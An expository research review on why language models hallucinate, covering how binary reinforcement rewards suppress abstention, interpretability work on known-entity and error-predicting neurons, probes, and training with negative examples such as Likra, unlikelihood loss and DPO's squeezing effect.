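Rewards for mathematics problems often use binary grading, and training uses these scores to update the model. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested how this affects abstention by training four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned 1 and everything else earned 0.

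To measure the effect, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unanswerable by, for example, deleting a condition or making it vague. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. A model trained in the standard way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of them unanswerable.

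Reinforcement learning reduced abstention in all four models. On UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The paper reports relative falls of more than 80% in some cases, but abstention rates were already low before training, so reinforcement learning made an existing fault worse.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Each cell below gives the result of standard training, followed by the result with the mixture.

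| Standard training → with 10% unanswerable | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained, unanswerable word problems (UMWP) | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Right, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
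| Right, competition mathematics (AMC 2023) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems but lost some accuracy. The smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to do so. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further. When they made up half the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

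The factual result is less convincing than it looks because every factual question was unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located. A model that abstained on all of them would score 100%. The mathematics results do show that the models could distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, because the same models still answered most solvable school problems correctly.

This reward also doesn't teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and q the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. The expected reward is u for abstaining and (1 − u)q for answering. If a problem is almost certainly solvable (u = 0.02) but very hard for the model (q = 0.05), the expected reward is 0.049 for guessing and 0.02 for abstaining, so the reward favors guessing even though the model will be wrong about 95% of the time. The mixture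 rewards a model for recognizing flawed questions, but most hallucinations about obscure facts come from questions that do have answers.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Shi and colleagues report that reasoning models, which developers train largely by this kind of reinforcement learning, tend to hallucinate more than other models, citing OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. But OpenAI's newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, which also reasons before answering, gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini, with nearly the same accuracy. In its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates less, "especially when reasoning". Reasoning can also correct errors that more knowledge would not fix, as when DeepSeek-R1 counts the letters in a word by spelling it out.

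Comparing released models can't settle the question, because they also differ in data, size and other post-training. Shi and colleagues controlled for those differences by testing the same models before and after training. They found that reinforcement learning can reduce abstention when abstaining earns no reward, and that changing the reward can reverse the effect while the models still reason before answering. The drop in abstention therefore came from what the training rewarded. The experiment didn't test factual questions that have answers, so it remains unclear whether reasoning itself raises or lowers errors about obscure facts.

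## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

Training can teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact only if the model's internal activity differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. If that difference exists and the model answers anyway, training against its wrong answers could teach it to use the difference to decide when to abstain. Without that difference, this training might only make the model avoid those particular answers, or abstain on whole kinds of question.

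### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, produces individual answers. A model's layers contain neurons, units that each compute a number for every token. One neuron often takes part in several unrelated functions, so the team trained a replacement for part of the model that uses 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Many features match a concept people can name, such as Texas. For each answer, the team drew a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The graph describes the replacement, so they checked it by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

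In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model. When Haiku continued a sentence about Batkin, as a base model would, it generated the answer pickleball. When it responded as an assistant, it generated an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of him. At the start of that apology, features related to sport promoted naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features for unfamiliar names activated this group. So did features active in almost any user-assistant conversation, which suggests that the assistant declines by default.

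In the Michael Jordan prompt, features for Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

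Haiku also invented answers when the team had not altered its features. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a member of the team, it replied that it couldn't confidently name any. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the team suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

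In this example, the model seems to have treated recognising the author's name as a sign that it could name a paper. Removing that false sign made the model abstain rather than give a correct title. The same mechanism might explain some of the invented references that the singleton rate doesn't account for, since an author's name can be much more familiar than the titles of their papers.

Nobody knows how many hallucinations arise this way. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Their interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The mechanism is probably not unique to Haiku, because Ferrando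 and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2.

### Neurons that predict errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual neurons associated with hallucination in six open models. They asked each model quiz questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, ten times per question, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron j, they measured its share of its layer's output at token t:

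$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's whole output and $h_t^{(j)}$ is neuron j's contribution to it. They averaged this measure over the tokens in the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a classifier to predict from these values whether the answer was wrong, with a penalty that drove most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with a positive weight are the H-Neurons, which make up at most 35 in every 100,000 neurons.

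The table compares this classifier with one trained on the same number of random neurons. The last column concerns things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Accuracy in detecting errors, random neurons → H-Neurons | Quiz questions | Biomedical questions | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% → 77% | 56% → 71% | 57% → 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% → 84% | 62% → 72% | 58% → 96% |
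| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 70% | 53% → 66% | 51% → 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% → 83% | 67% → 74% | 70% → 97% |

The classifier was trained only on quiz questions, so its results on biomedical questions show that the signal carries over to some extent, but it failed on questions about invented subjects in Llama-3.1-8B. It also uses neuron activity from while the model is writing its answer, so it doesn't show that the model had a sign of ignorance before it started writing. Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects, so some of these neurons may respond to obscurity rather than error.

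To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. They measured the effect on "over-compliance", such as answering a question about cats' feathers as if cats had them, following a misleading passage, giving up a right answer when the user objects, or helping with a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with activity, though not steadily in every model. They didn't report how the error rate on ordinary factual questions changed, but they interpret hallucination as a form of over-compliance in which the model supplies an answer because the user wants one. They also say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping a model useful.

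The neurons appear to form during pretraining. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers unchanged to the base models and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers scored above 0.5 for all six base models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on quiz questions. In most of the models, post-training also changed these neurons less than it changed others.

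Gao and colleagues attribute this to next-token prediction, but their experiment supports only their claim about when it arises. A model pretrained with negative examples would still get some questions wrong and might have similar neurons, so testing whether training only on positive examples is the cause would require comparing models pretrained with and without negative ones.

### Replications in 2026

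Other researchers have confirmed that small sets of neurons can predict errors, but switching those neurons off has not made models more accurate. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) selected nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predicted errors on quiz questions with an AUROC of 0.81. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so about 1 point of the 2.4-point drop was specific to the nine. The grader marks abstentions as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the model declining to answer.

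The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in this model were strongly correlated with neurons left out of the selection, and refitting the classifier on resampled data produced a partly different selection. If many neurons carry the same information, suppressing a few leaves most of that information in place.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found that switching the neurons off in three models changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance. They also trained classifiers in five models, each on one of six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgments, so it was usually wrong about which answers were errors.

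Some of those subjects involve a different kind of task, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or spotting vulnerable code, where a mistake isn't an invented fact. Cavus and colleagues tested only factual questions and got better results. Their quiz classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. A detector may therefore work better on new facts than on a new kind of task.

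The link to compliance has partly held up. In a replication published on a personal website, Hugo Nguyen found 38 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Amplifying them made the model follow misleading passages 6.3 percentage points more often, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. But *Progress*, a March 2026 update on the same replication, attributes the reported effect on harmful requests to cutting off responses after 256 tokens. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, amplification changed how the model complied but not how often.

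### Predicting errors before the answer begins

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. If a probe can predict an error before the model writes its first token, the hidden state contains some information related to that error. That information may not show that the model lacks the answer, and the model may not use it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, perhaps because longer prompts describe harder tasks. A probe could pick up prompt length from the hidden state.

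In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) controlled for such clues by comparing each probe with classifiers given only the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. The 784 questions included obscure ones whose answers were probably in the training data. For example, Qwen3-1.7B confidently gave the wrong name when asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony.

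For that model, the hidden state improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. It helped more in predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. But all 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and it never declined any of the obscure older questions. Qwen seems to have been reacting more to recent dates than to missing facts.

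Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden state in the direction associated with refusal. Most of the wrong answers began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals, and forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden state worked equally well. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. This direction controls how the model starts its reply and has little to do with the information it has stored.

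Probes often do poorly on unfamiliar data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that simple probes and more complex detectors performed close to chance on data unlike their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a method based on the model's confidence predicted errors on unfamiliar subjects better than a probe did, although a hidden state contains far more information than a single confidence score. Changing the prompt seems to matter less. In *HACK* (2025), probes trained under one style of prompt to detect errors that models make despite having the right knowledge also worked under other styles.

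### When the sign is there and the model still answers

The best evidence that models fail to act on signs of ignorance comes from questions that have no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that left out the information needed. Just before the first token, the researchers compared the model's highest score for a token that could begin an answer (from a set C) with its highest score for one that could begin an abstention (from a set A):

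$$\Delta = \max_{c \in C} z_c - \max_{a \in A} z_a$$

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components of each model that affect Δ most, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering. This seems different from Haiku, where declining was the default and signs of knowledge overrode it. Both accounts can be right, since they concern different models and questions.

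Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold cut wrong attempts at unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier trained on the same components, with labels marking which questions were answerable, did better. It decided correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the model's own Δ, and cut abstentions on answerable questions to 13%. The models' activity therefore contained information about answerability that their output did not fully reflect.

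Some of that information could still be about wording, because none of the eight methods in the main comparison used only the text of the question. But not all of it was specific to the training datasets, because the classifier also beat Δ by about 7 points on two new datasets. Shi and colleagues' reward for abstaining on unanswerable problems may have worked similarly, by connecting a signal already present in the models to the decision to abstain.

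Obscure facts are a harder case because the question has an answer, and its wording may not reveal whether the model knows it. Kazei found little sign in Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state that the model didn't know an answer, but much more in Llama 3.2 3B's, where using the hidden state improved predictions of correctness by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. About 81% of the probe's advantage over always guessing the most common outcome remained when the dataset changed. During post-training, Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. That training may have strengthened the signal, but the three models differ in many other ways, so confirming this would require comparing one model before and after such training.

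## Experiments that compare positive with negative examples

Preference pairs can't show how much a model learns from wrong answers alone, because training uses each wrong answer together with a better one. Hamdan and Yuret trained on right and wrong answers separately, so they could vary the number of each. They found that, on multiple-choice tests, a wrong answer can raise accuracy ten times as much as a right one during part of training. This would strongly support the positive-only hypothesis if it also held for the text that models write.

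### A model of right answers and a model of wrong ones

Hamdan and Yuret took a language model such as Mistral-7B and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained the positive adapter on questions with right answers, and the negative adapter on the same questions with wrong answers picked at random from the other options. Both adapters learned by ordinary maximum likelihood. The negative adapter therefore learns to give wrong answers, and no training step makes wrong answers less probable. The contrast comes only afterwards, when both adapters score each candidate answer a to a question q:

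$$s(a) = \log p^{+}(a \mid q) - \log p^{-}(a \mid q)$$

The combined system, called Likra (for "likelihood ratio"), chooses the answer with the highest score.

One of the two tests was ARC, a set of school science questions. One question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The log-likelihoods below are invented to show the calculation.

| Option | Positive adapter | Negative adapter | Difference |
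|---|---|---|---|
| Luster (right) | −0.60 | −0.90 | **0.30** |
| Mass | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Weight | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.15 |
| Hardness | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.15 |

The positive adapter gives hardness its highest score, so it would choose hardness on its own. Likra chooses luster because the negative adapter gives hardness an even higher score and luster a low one.

Wrong options like "hardness" are common in this test. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) put a question in ARC's Challenge Set only if two simple programs got it wrong. One program searched web text for a sentence that stated the answer. The other chose the option whose words most often appear near the question's words. "Hardness", for example, appears unusually often near "mineral".

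### Results

Hamdan and Yuret trained on up to 6,615 ARC questions and tested on 1,172 others from the Challenge Set. They also used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best continuation of a short passage. Each cell gives accuracy before training, after training on right answers, and after adding the negative adapter.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 66.3% → 81.2% | 83.2% → 84.7% → 96.3% |
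| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% → 64.1% → 80.6% | 84.6% → 83.6% → 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% → 54.9% → 73.2% | 73.1% → 72.5% → 90.7% |

The models had to choose an option, so Mistral-7B's errors on ARC fell from 40.0% of all questions to 18.8%.

Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, where only eight more training updates added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of right answers added less than 1 point on average. The tenfold figure applies to this steep part of the curve. Over the whole ARC training set, right answers added 6.3 points to Mistral-7B's accuracy and wrong answers added another 14.9, about 2.4 times as much.

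The method also worked without any training on right answers. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive adapter with the untrained base model, accuracy jumped at a similar point and stayed well above that of the model trained only on right answers.

They also tried three kinds of wrong answer to questions such as "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt. Near misses from the question's own options, such as "salt water", helped most. Wrong answers to other ARC questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", helped less. Even HellaSwag endings such as "is playing the piano" brought accuracy to about 70%, roughly 4 points above training on right answers alone. Those endings contain no information about compounds, so some of Likra's advantage probably comes from comparing two models rather than from the content of the wrong answers.

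Training the negative adapter made plausible wrong answers to test questions much more probable and right answers less probable, although the adapter had never trained on a right answer. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science. In their view, the base model already had the knowledge to answer the questions but also gave high probability to answers that only sounded right, and training on wrong answers taught it to distinguish those from right answers.

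### Truth, wording or plausibility

The negative adapter could also help without learning which answers are true. It might learn how wrong options are worded, or what a plausible answer looks like, so that subtracting its score removes the advantage of options that only sound likely.

Wording is a serious problem on HellaSwag because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the right endings from video captions and WikiHow articles, and generated the wrong ones with OpenAI's first GPT model. They kept the wrong endings that BERT, another early language model, could not easily distinguish from human text, then had people remove any that seemed realistic. The difference between Hamdan and Yuret's positive adapter, trained on the right endings, and their negative adapter, trained on the wrong ones, could therefore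 work as a detector of machine-written text.

Later models can easily detect these differences. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct HellaSwag ending without seeing the passage it continues. The model got 87% right, where guessing would get 25%. Mistral-7B got 83.2% with the passage.

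Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions. It found language errors in 24.1% of the right endings and 68.6% of the sets of three wrong endings. If errors occur independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings have one, which is much closer to the rate for right endings. But 85.1% of questions had a wholly implausible wrong option, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". In 8.0% of questions, more than one ending was acceptable. A model that judged only by meaning would have to guess on those, yet Likra scored 96.3%, slightly above the 95.6% that people scored in the original study. Likra's HellaSwag results are therefore weak evidence that it recognises truth.

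The ARC results are more convincing because examiners wrote both the right and the wrong options. The options can still reveal the answer. In one MMLU-Pro chemistry question, nine of the ten options end in "J/K" and the right one is just "0". But on MMLU, which also draws on human exams, Chandak and colleagues' classifier chose the right option only 39% of the time without seeing the questions, against 25% for guessing.

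*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found that language models could also beat a simple baseline on ARC when given only the answer options, without the question. They did worse when they had to judge each option separately, so part of their success came from comparing options, for instance by inferring what question would fit all four. Likra scores each option separately, so it can't compare them.

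One of Hamdan and Yuret's comparisons is also evidence that wording isn't the full explanation. Wrong answers to other ARC questions have the same style as near misses, because both are wrong options from the same test, but they helped less.

The fast improvement could mean that the model already had the knowledge, but a model can also learn stylistic cues quickly. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT passed 59% accuracy on SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, after training on only 64 examples. With the full training set it reached 86.7%, and it still reached 74.8% when they removed the passages.

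General plausibility is harder to rule out as an explanation for Likra's gain. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) removed an option's general plausibility without any training, by dividing its probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised GPT-3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2 to 5 points, depending on the model's size, and lowered it on HellaSwag by 7 to 24 points, compared with ordinary length-adjusted scoring. Likra improved accuracy on both tests by much more than 5 points, so general plausibility probably explains little of its gain, although the two studies used different models.

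Holtzman and colleagues' method doesn't remove plausibility that depends on the question, such as the association between "mineral" and "hardness", but the negative adapter might. If the adapter had learned only to give answers that suit the question, right answers should also have become more probable, but they became less probable. A mixture of wording and plausibility could still produce this pattern.

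Two changes to the second adapter's training would help to separate the explanations:

| Train the second adapter on | If wording explains the gain | If plausibility explains it | If knowledge of the truth explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong options without their questions | Most of the gain remains | Most of it disappears | Most of it disappears |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong options, with questions | Most of it disappears | Most of it remains | Most of it disappears |

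A third check would use only right answers and score each option by how much the positive adapter raised its probability above the base model's. This would show how much of the gain comes from using a ratio. No published study appears to have run these checks on Likra. Chandak and colleagues' classifier is the closest to the first check, but it chooses among all the options at once.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

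Even if Likra recognises true answers, choosing one from a list is easier than writing one. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same mathematics problems with and without answer options, and measured how well different ways of grading agreed with the actual correctness of its written answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, multiple-choice grading scored 0.26, mostly because the model chose right answers that it couldn't produce by itself. Grading by a small language model, which compared each written answer with a reference answer, scored 0.97.

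Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that Likra's two adapters make it hard to generate text. One likely reason is that the ratio of their probabilities can favour text that is very improbable under both. Suppose a sensible next token has probability 0.6 under the positive adapter and 0.3 under the negative one, for a ratio of 2. A nonsensical token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 100. This matters little when a model chooses among four sensible exam answers, but when it generates text, it chooses from its whole vocabulary.

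The tests also don't measure abstention. Every question has a correct option, and Likra picks the one with the highest score, even if it scores only slightly higher than the rest. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using the method to detect hallucinations, which would require a cutoff that separates true answers from false ones across different questions, whereas choosing the best of four options doesn't. The method also can't supply a birthday that the base model never learned.

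### The anti-model study

The idea that imitation makes unwanted text more probable predates current chatbots. Wick, Silverstein and colleagues tested it in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020), using the output of a deliberately flawed "anti-model" as negative examples. Their anti-model was a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. One of its sentences begins "the organization 's desire for pork tends to lock in business".

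The team trained larger neural language models on real sentences alone and measured the probability they assigned to both real and trigram text. As the models learned real English, they also assigned more probability to the trigram text. Longer training, more data and larger models all increased this effect, although it partly reversed late in training. Larger versions of GPT-2 also assigned more probability to trigram text than smaller versions did.

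Adding a loss term that made the trigram text less probable reversed the effect, and in most cases performance on real text worsened only modestly. The added term also helped the largest of the older recurrent networks with grammar, such as making the verb agree with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The network's error rate fell from 12.9% to 7.0% on sentences with five such distracting nouns, but rose from 0.7% to 1.2% on sentences with none, because nearby words are then a good guide to the verb. The negative text made almost no difference to GPT-2, which had much more pretraining.

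The effect also depended on how closely the negative text resembled real text. Text from a model that looked back only one word helped less, probably because it was too unlike English. Text from a model that looked back three words could make the recurrent networks worse, perhaps because it was too close to the real sentences. Negative examples that resemble real text may therefore help only if they are still clearly wrong. Trigram sentences are mostly incoherent rather than plausible falsehoods, so the study supports the mechanism behind the positive-only hypothesis but doesn't measure hallucination.

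### Varying only the negative examples

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, by Di, Han and colleagues (2026), is the most direct recent follow-up to the near-miss result. They trained three models on mathematics with DPO after reinforcement learning. The preferred answers were always correct solutions from the model in training, and only the source of the rejected answers changed. In one condition, the rejected answers were ordinary wrong solutions. In another, they came from a model trained to reach wrong answers through convincing reasoning. In one example, the team's quality scorer gave a convincing wrong solution 3.34, a correct one 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

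Convincing wrong answers gave the best average accuracy for all three models, and they were the only negative examples that consistently improved on reinforcement learning alone. The average improvement was 2.03%, far smaller than Likra's. The comparison didn't hold the amount of computation fixed, because the team had to train the scorer and the model that wrote the wrong answers. The results support the idea that near misses help models that write out their solutions, but the experiment tested mathematical and scientific reasoning rather than how often models invent facts.

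When training on wrong text improves a model, the improvement may not come from marking the text as wrong. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to imitate incorrect reasoning, which makes the model more likely to produce it, can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Some of the benefit may come from useful steps in the failed solutions.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) varied the label instead of the text, fine-tuning models on the same kind of insecure code with or without warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Both groups of models wrote insecure code about equally often. As with the labelled false documents in *Believe It or Not*, putting a warning in the text didn't make it work as a negative example.

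In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of preferred and rejected examples separately within a single training run. They recorded the answers that a model gave at the end of DPO, then calculated whether each kind of example was pushing the model towards those answers at earlier checkpoints. On prompts like the training data, most of the push came from the preferred examples. On a related but different set of prompts, the rejected examples pushed against the final answers at first and towards them later, while the preferred examples did the opposite. Negative examples may therefore matter more for how training carries over to new prompts. But the method measures movement towards the model's final answers, whether or not they are true.

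Two 2026 studies did measure hallucination. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), language models wrote false code completions, such as calls to the wrong method. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 100,000 rows of the resulting data raised exact matches on a test of such errors by 18.8 points. The study used the false completions partly to find difficult examples, so that the model could train on fewer correct completions without losing quality. Negative examples can therefore help developers choose better positive ones, and the 18.8-point gain alone doesn't show how much training against the false completions helped.

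*FINER* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Some questions contained a false detail, such as the wrong colour for a rock, and the model had to point out the mistake. Training used DPO, so every question, accurate or false, came with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training only on the false questions improved on the original model, but training on both kinds worked better. With only false questions, a model can do well in training by objecting to every question, so it also needs accurate ones to learn when to answer.

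## Loss terms that push false text down or separate it from true text

Hamdan and Yuret's method never makes a wrong answer less probable during training. Other methods lower that probability directly by adding a loss term that grows with the probability of text marked as false. This can make a particular falsehood rare, but the probability it loses must move to other text, which may also be false.

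### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a simple term of this kind. If the model should avoid the token c at position t, the term is

$$L_{\mathrm{UL}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The unlikelihood loss for an unwanted token is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight α, to the ordinary loss on the correct text.

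Welleck and colleagues designed the method to stop repetition. In a standard model's continuations, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The method used tokens that had already appeared in the text as negative examples, so nobody had to label them. The trained models wrote less repetitive and less dull text, but the experiments didn't test whether the text was true. To use the method against hallucination, someone has to mark the false tokens.

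Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to one false answer, 0.3 to another, and 0.2 to the true answer, and someone marks the first answer as false. If we remove that answer and rescale the other two, the remaining false answer has a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.4. The model now gives a false answer 60% of the time instead of 80%, but its most likely answer is still false.

In practice, training changes the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The unlikelihood term lowers the marked answer's score in proportion to its probability. It raises the other scores by the same total, divided among them in proportion to their probabilities. The table shows the push on each score, with α = 1 in the last row.

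| Loss | First falsehood (0.5) | Second falsehood (0.3) | Truth (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on the truth | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Unlikelihood on the first falsehood | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Both | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

Used alone, the unlikelihood term raises the second falsehood's score more than the truth's, because the second falsehood was already more probable. Adding a maximum likelihood term fixes this, but someone must supply the true answer. The combined loss still doesn't lower the second falsehood's score, as maximum likelihood alone would, because the two terms cancel out there. If the first falsehood had a probability above 0.5, the combined loss would raise the second falsehood's score.

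### The squeezing effect

Some losses lower the log-probability of the rejected text, log p, instead of raising log(1 − p). Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that these losses can have a large side effect, which they call the squeezing effect, when the rejected text is already unlikely.

Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, and training rejects the last. The push on the rejected answer's score is 1 − p, or 0.99, and each of the other scores rises by that answer's own probability. One large training step, with a step size of 1, gives:

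| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 69% |
| Second | 25% | 20% |
| Third | 14% | 10% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected answer's probability fell by less than one percentage point, but the most likely answer's rose by nine, nearly all of it from the two answers in between. If the second answer was the true one, the model's chance of stating a falsehood rose from 75% to 80%. The unlikelihood term would have almost no effect here and would leave the most likely answer at about 60%, because its push shrinks with the rejected answer's probability.

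DPO pushes down rejected answers in the same way, though the push weakens once it has separated the rejected answer from the preferred one. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. During DPO, nearly all of them became less likely, including the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the model's own top choices, whose log-probability, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

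*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in models that answer questions about images to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model would hardly ever give. This is another reason to prefer near misses to absurd answers, which helped less in Hamdan and Yuret's tests.

Ren and Sutherland reduced the effect by first fine-tuning the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated this model's responses better than the standard model's 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time. Many rejected answers in that dataset are reasonable. If they were false, this method would first teach the model falsehoods and then train it against them.

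Ren and Sutherland's finding about hallucination concerns ordinary SFT, which has no negative term. As training went on, the model became steadily more likely to respond to one training question with the answer to another. Good answers that were not in the training data became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, which suggests that the steady rise came from training on those particular answers. Ren and Sutherland give this as a hypothetical explanation for one type of hallucination, in which a model answers question A with facts from question B. They measured probabilities, not how often the models made this mistake.

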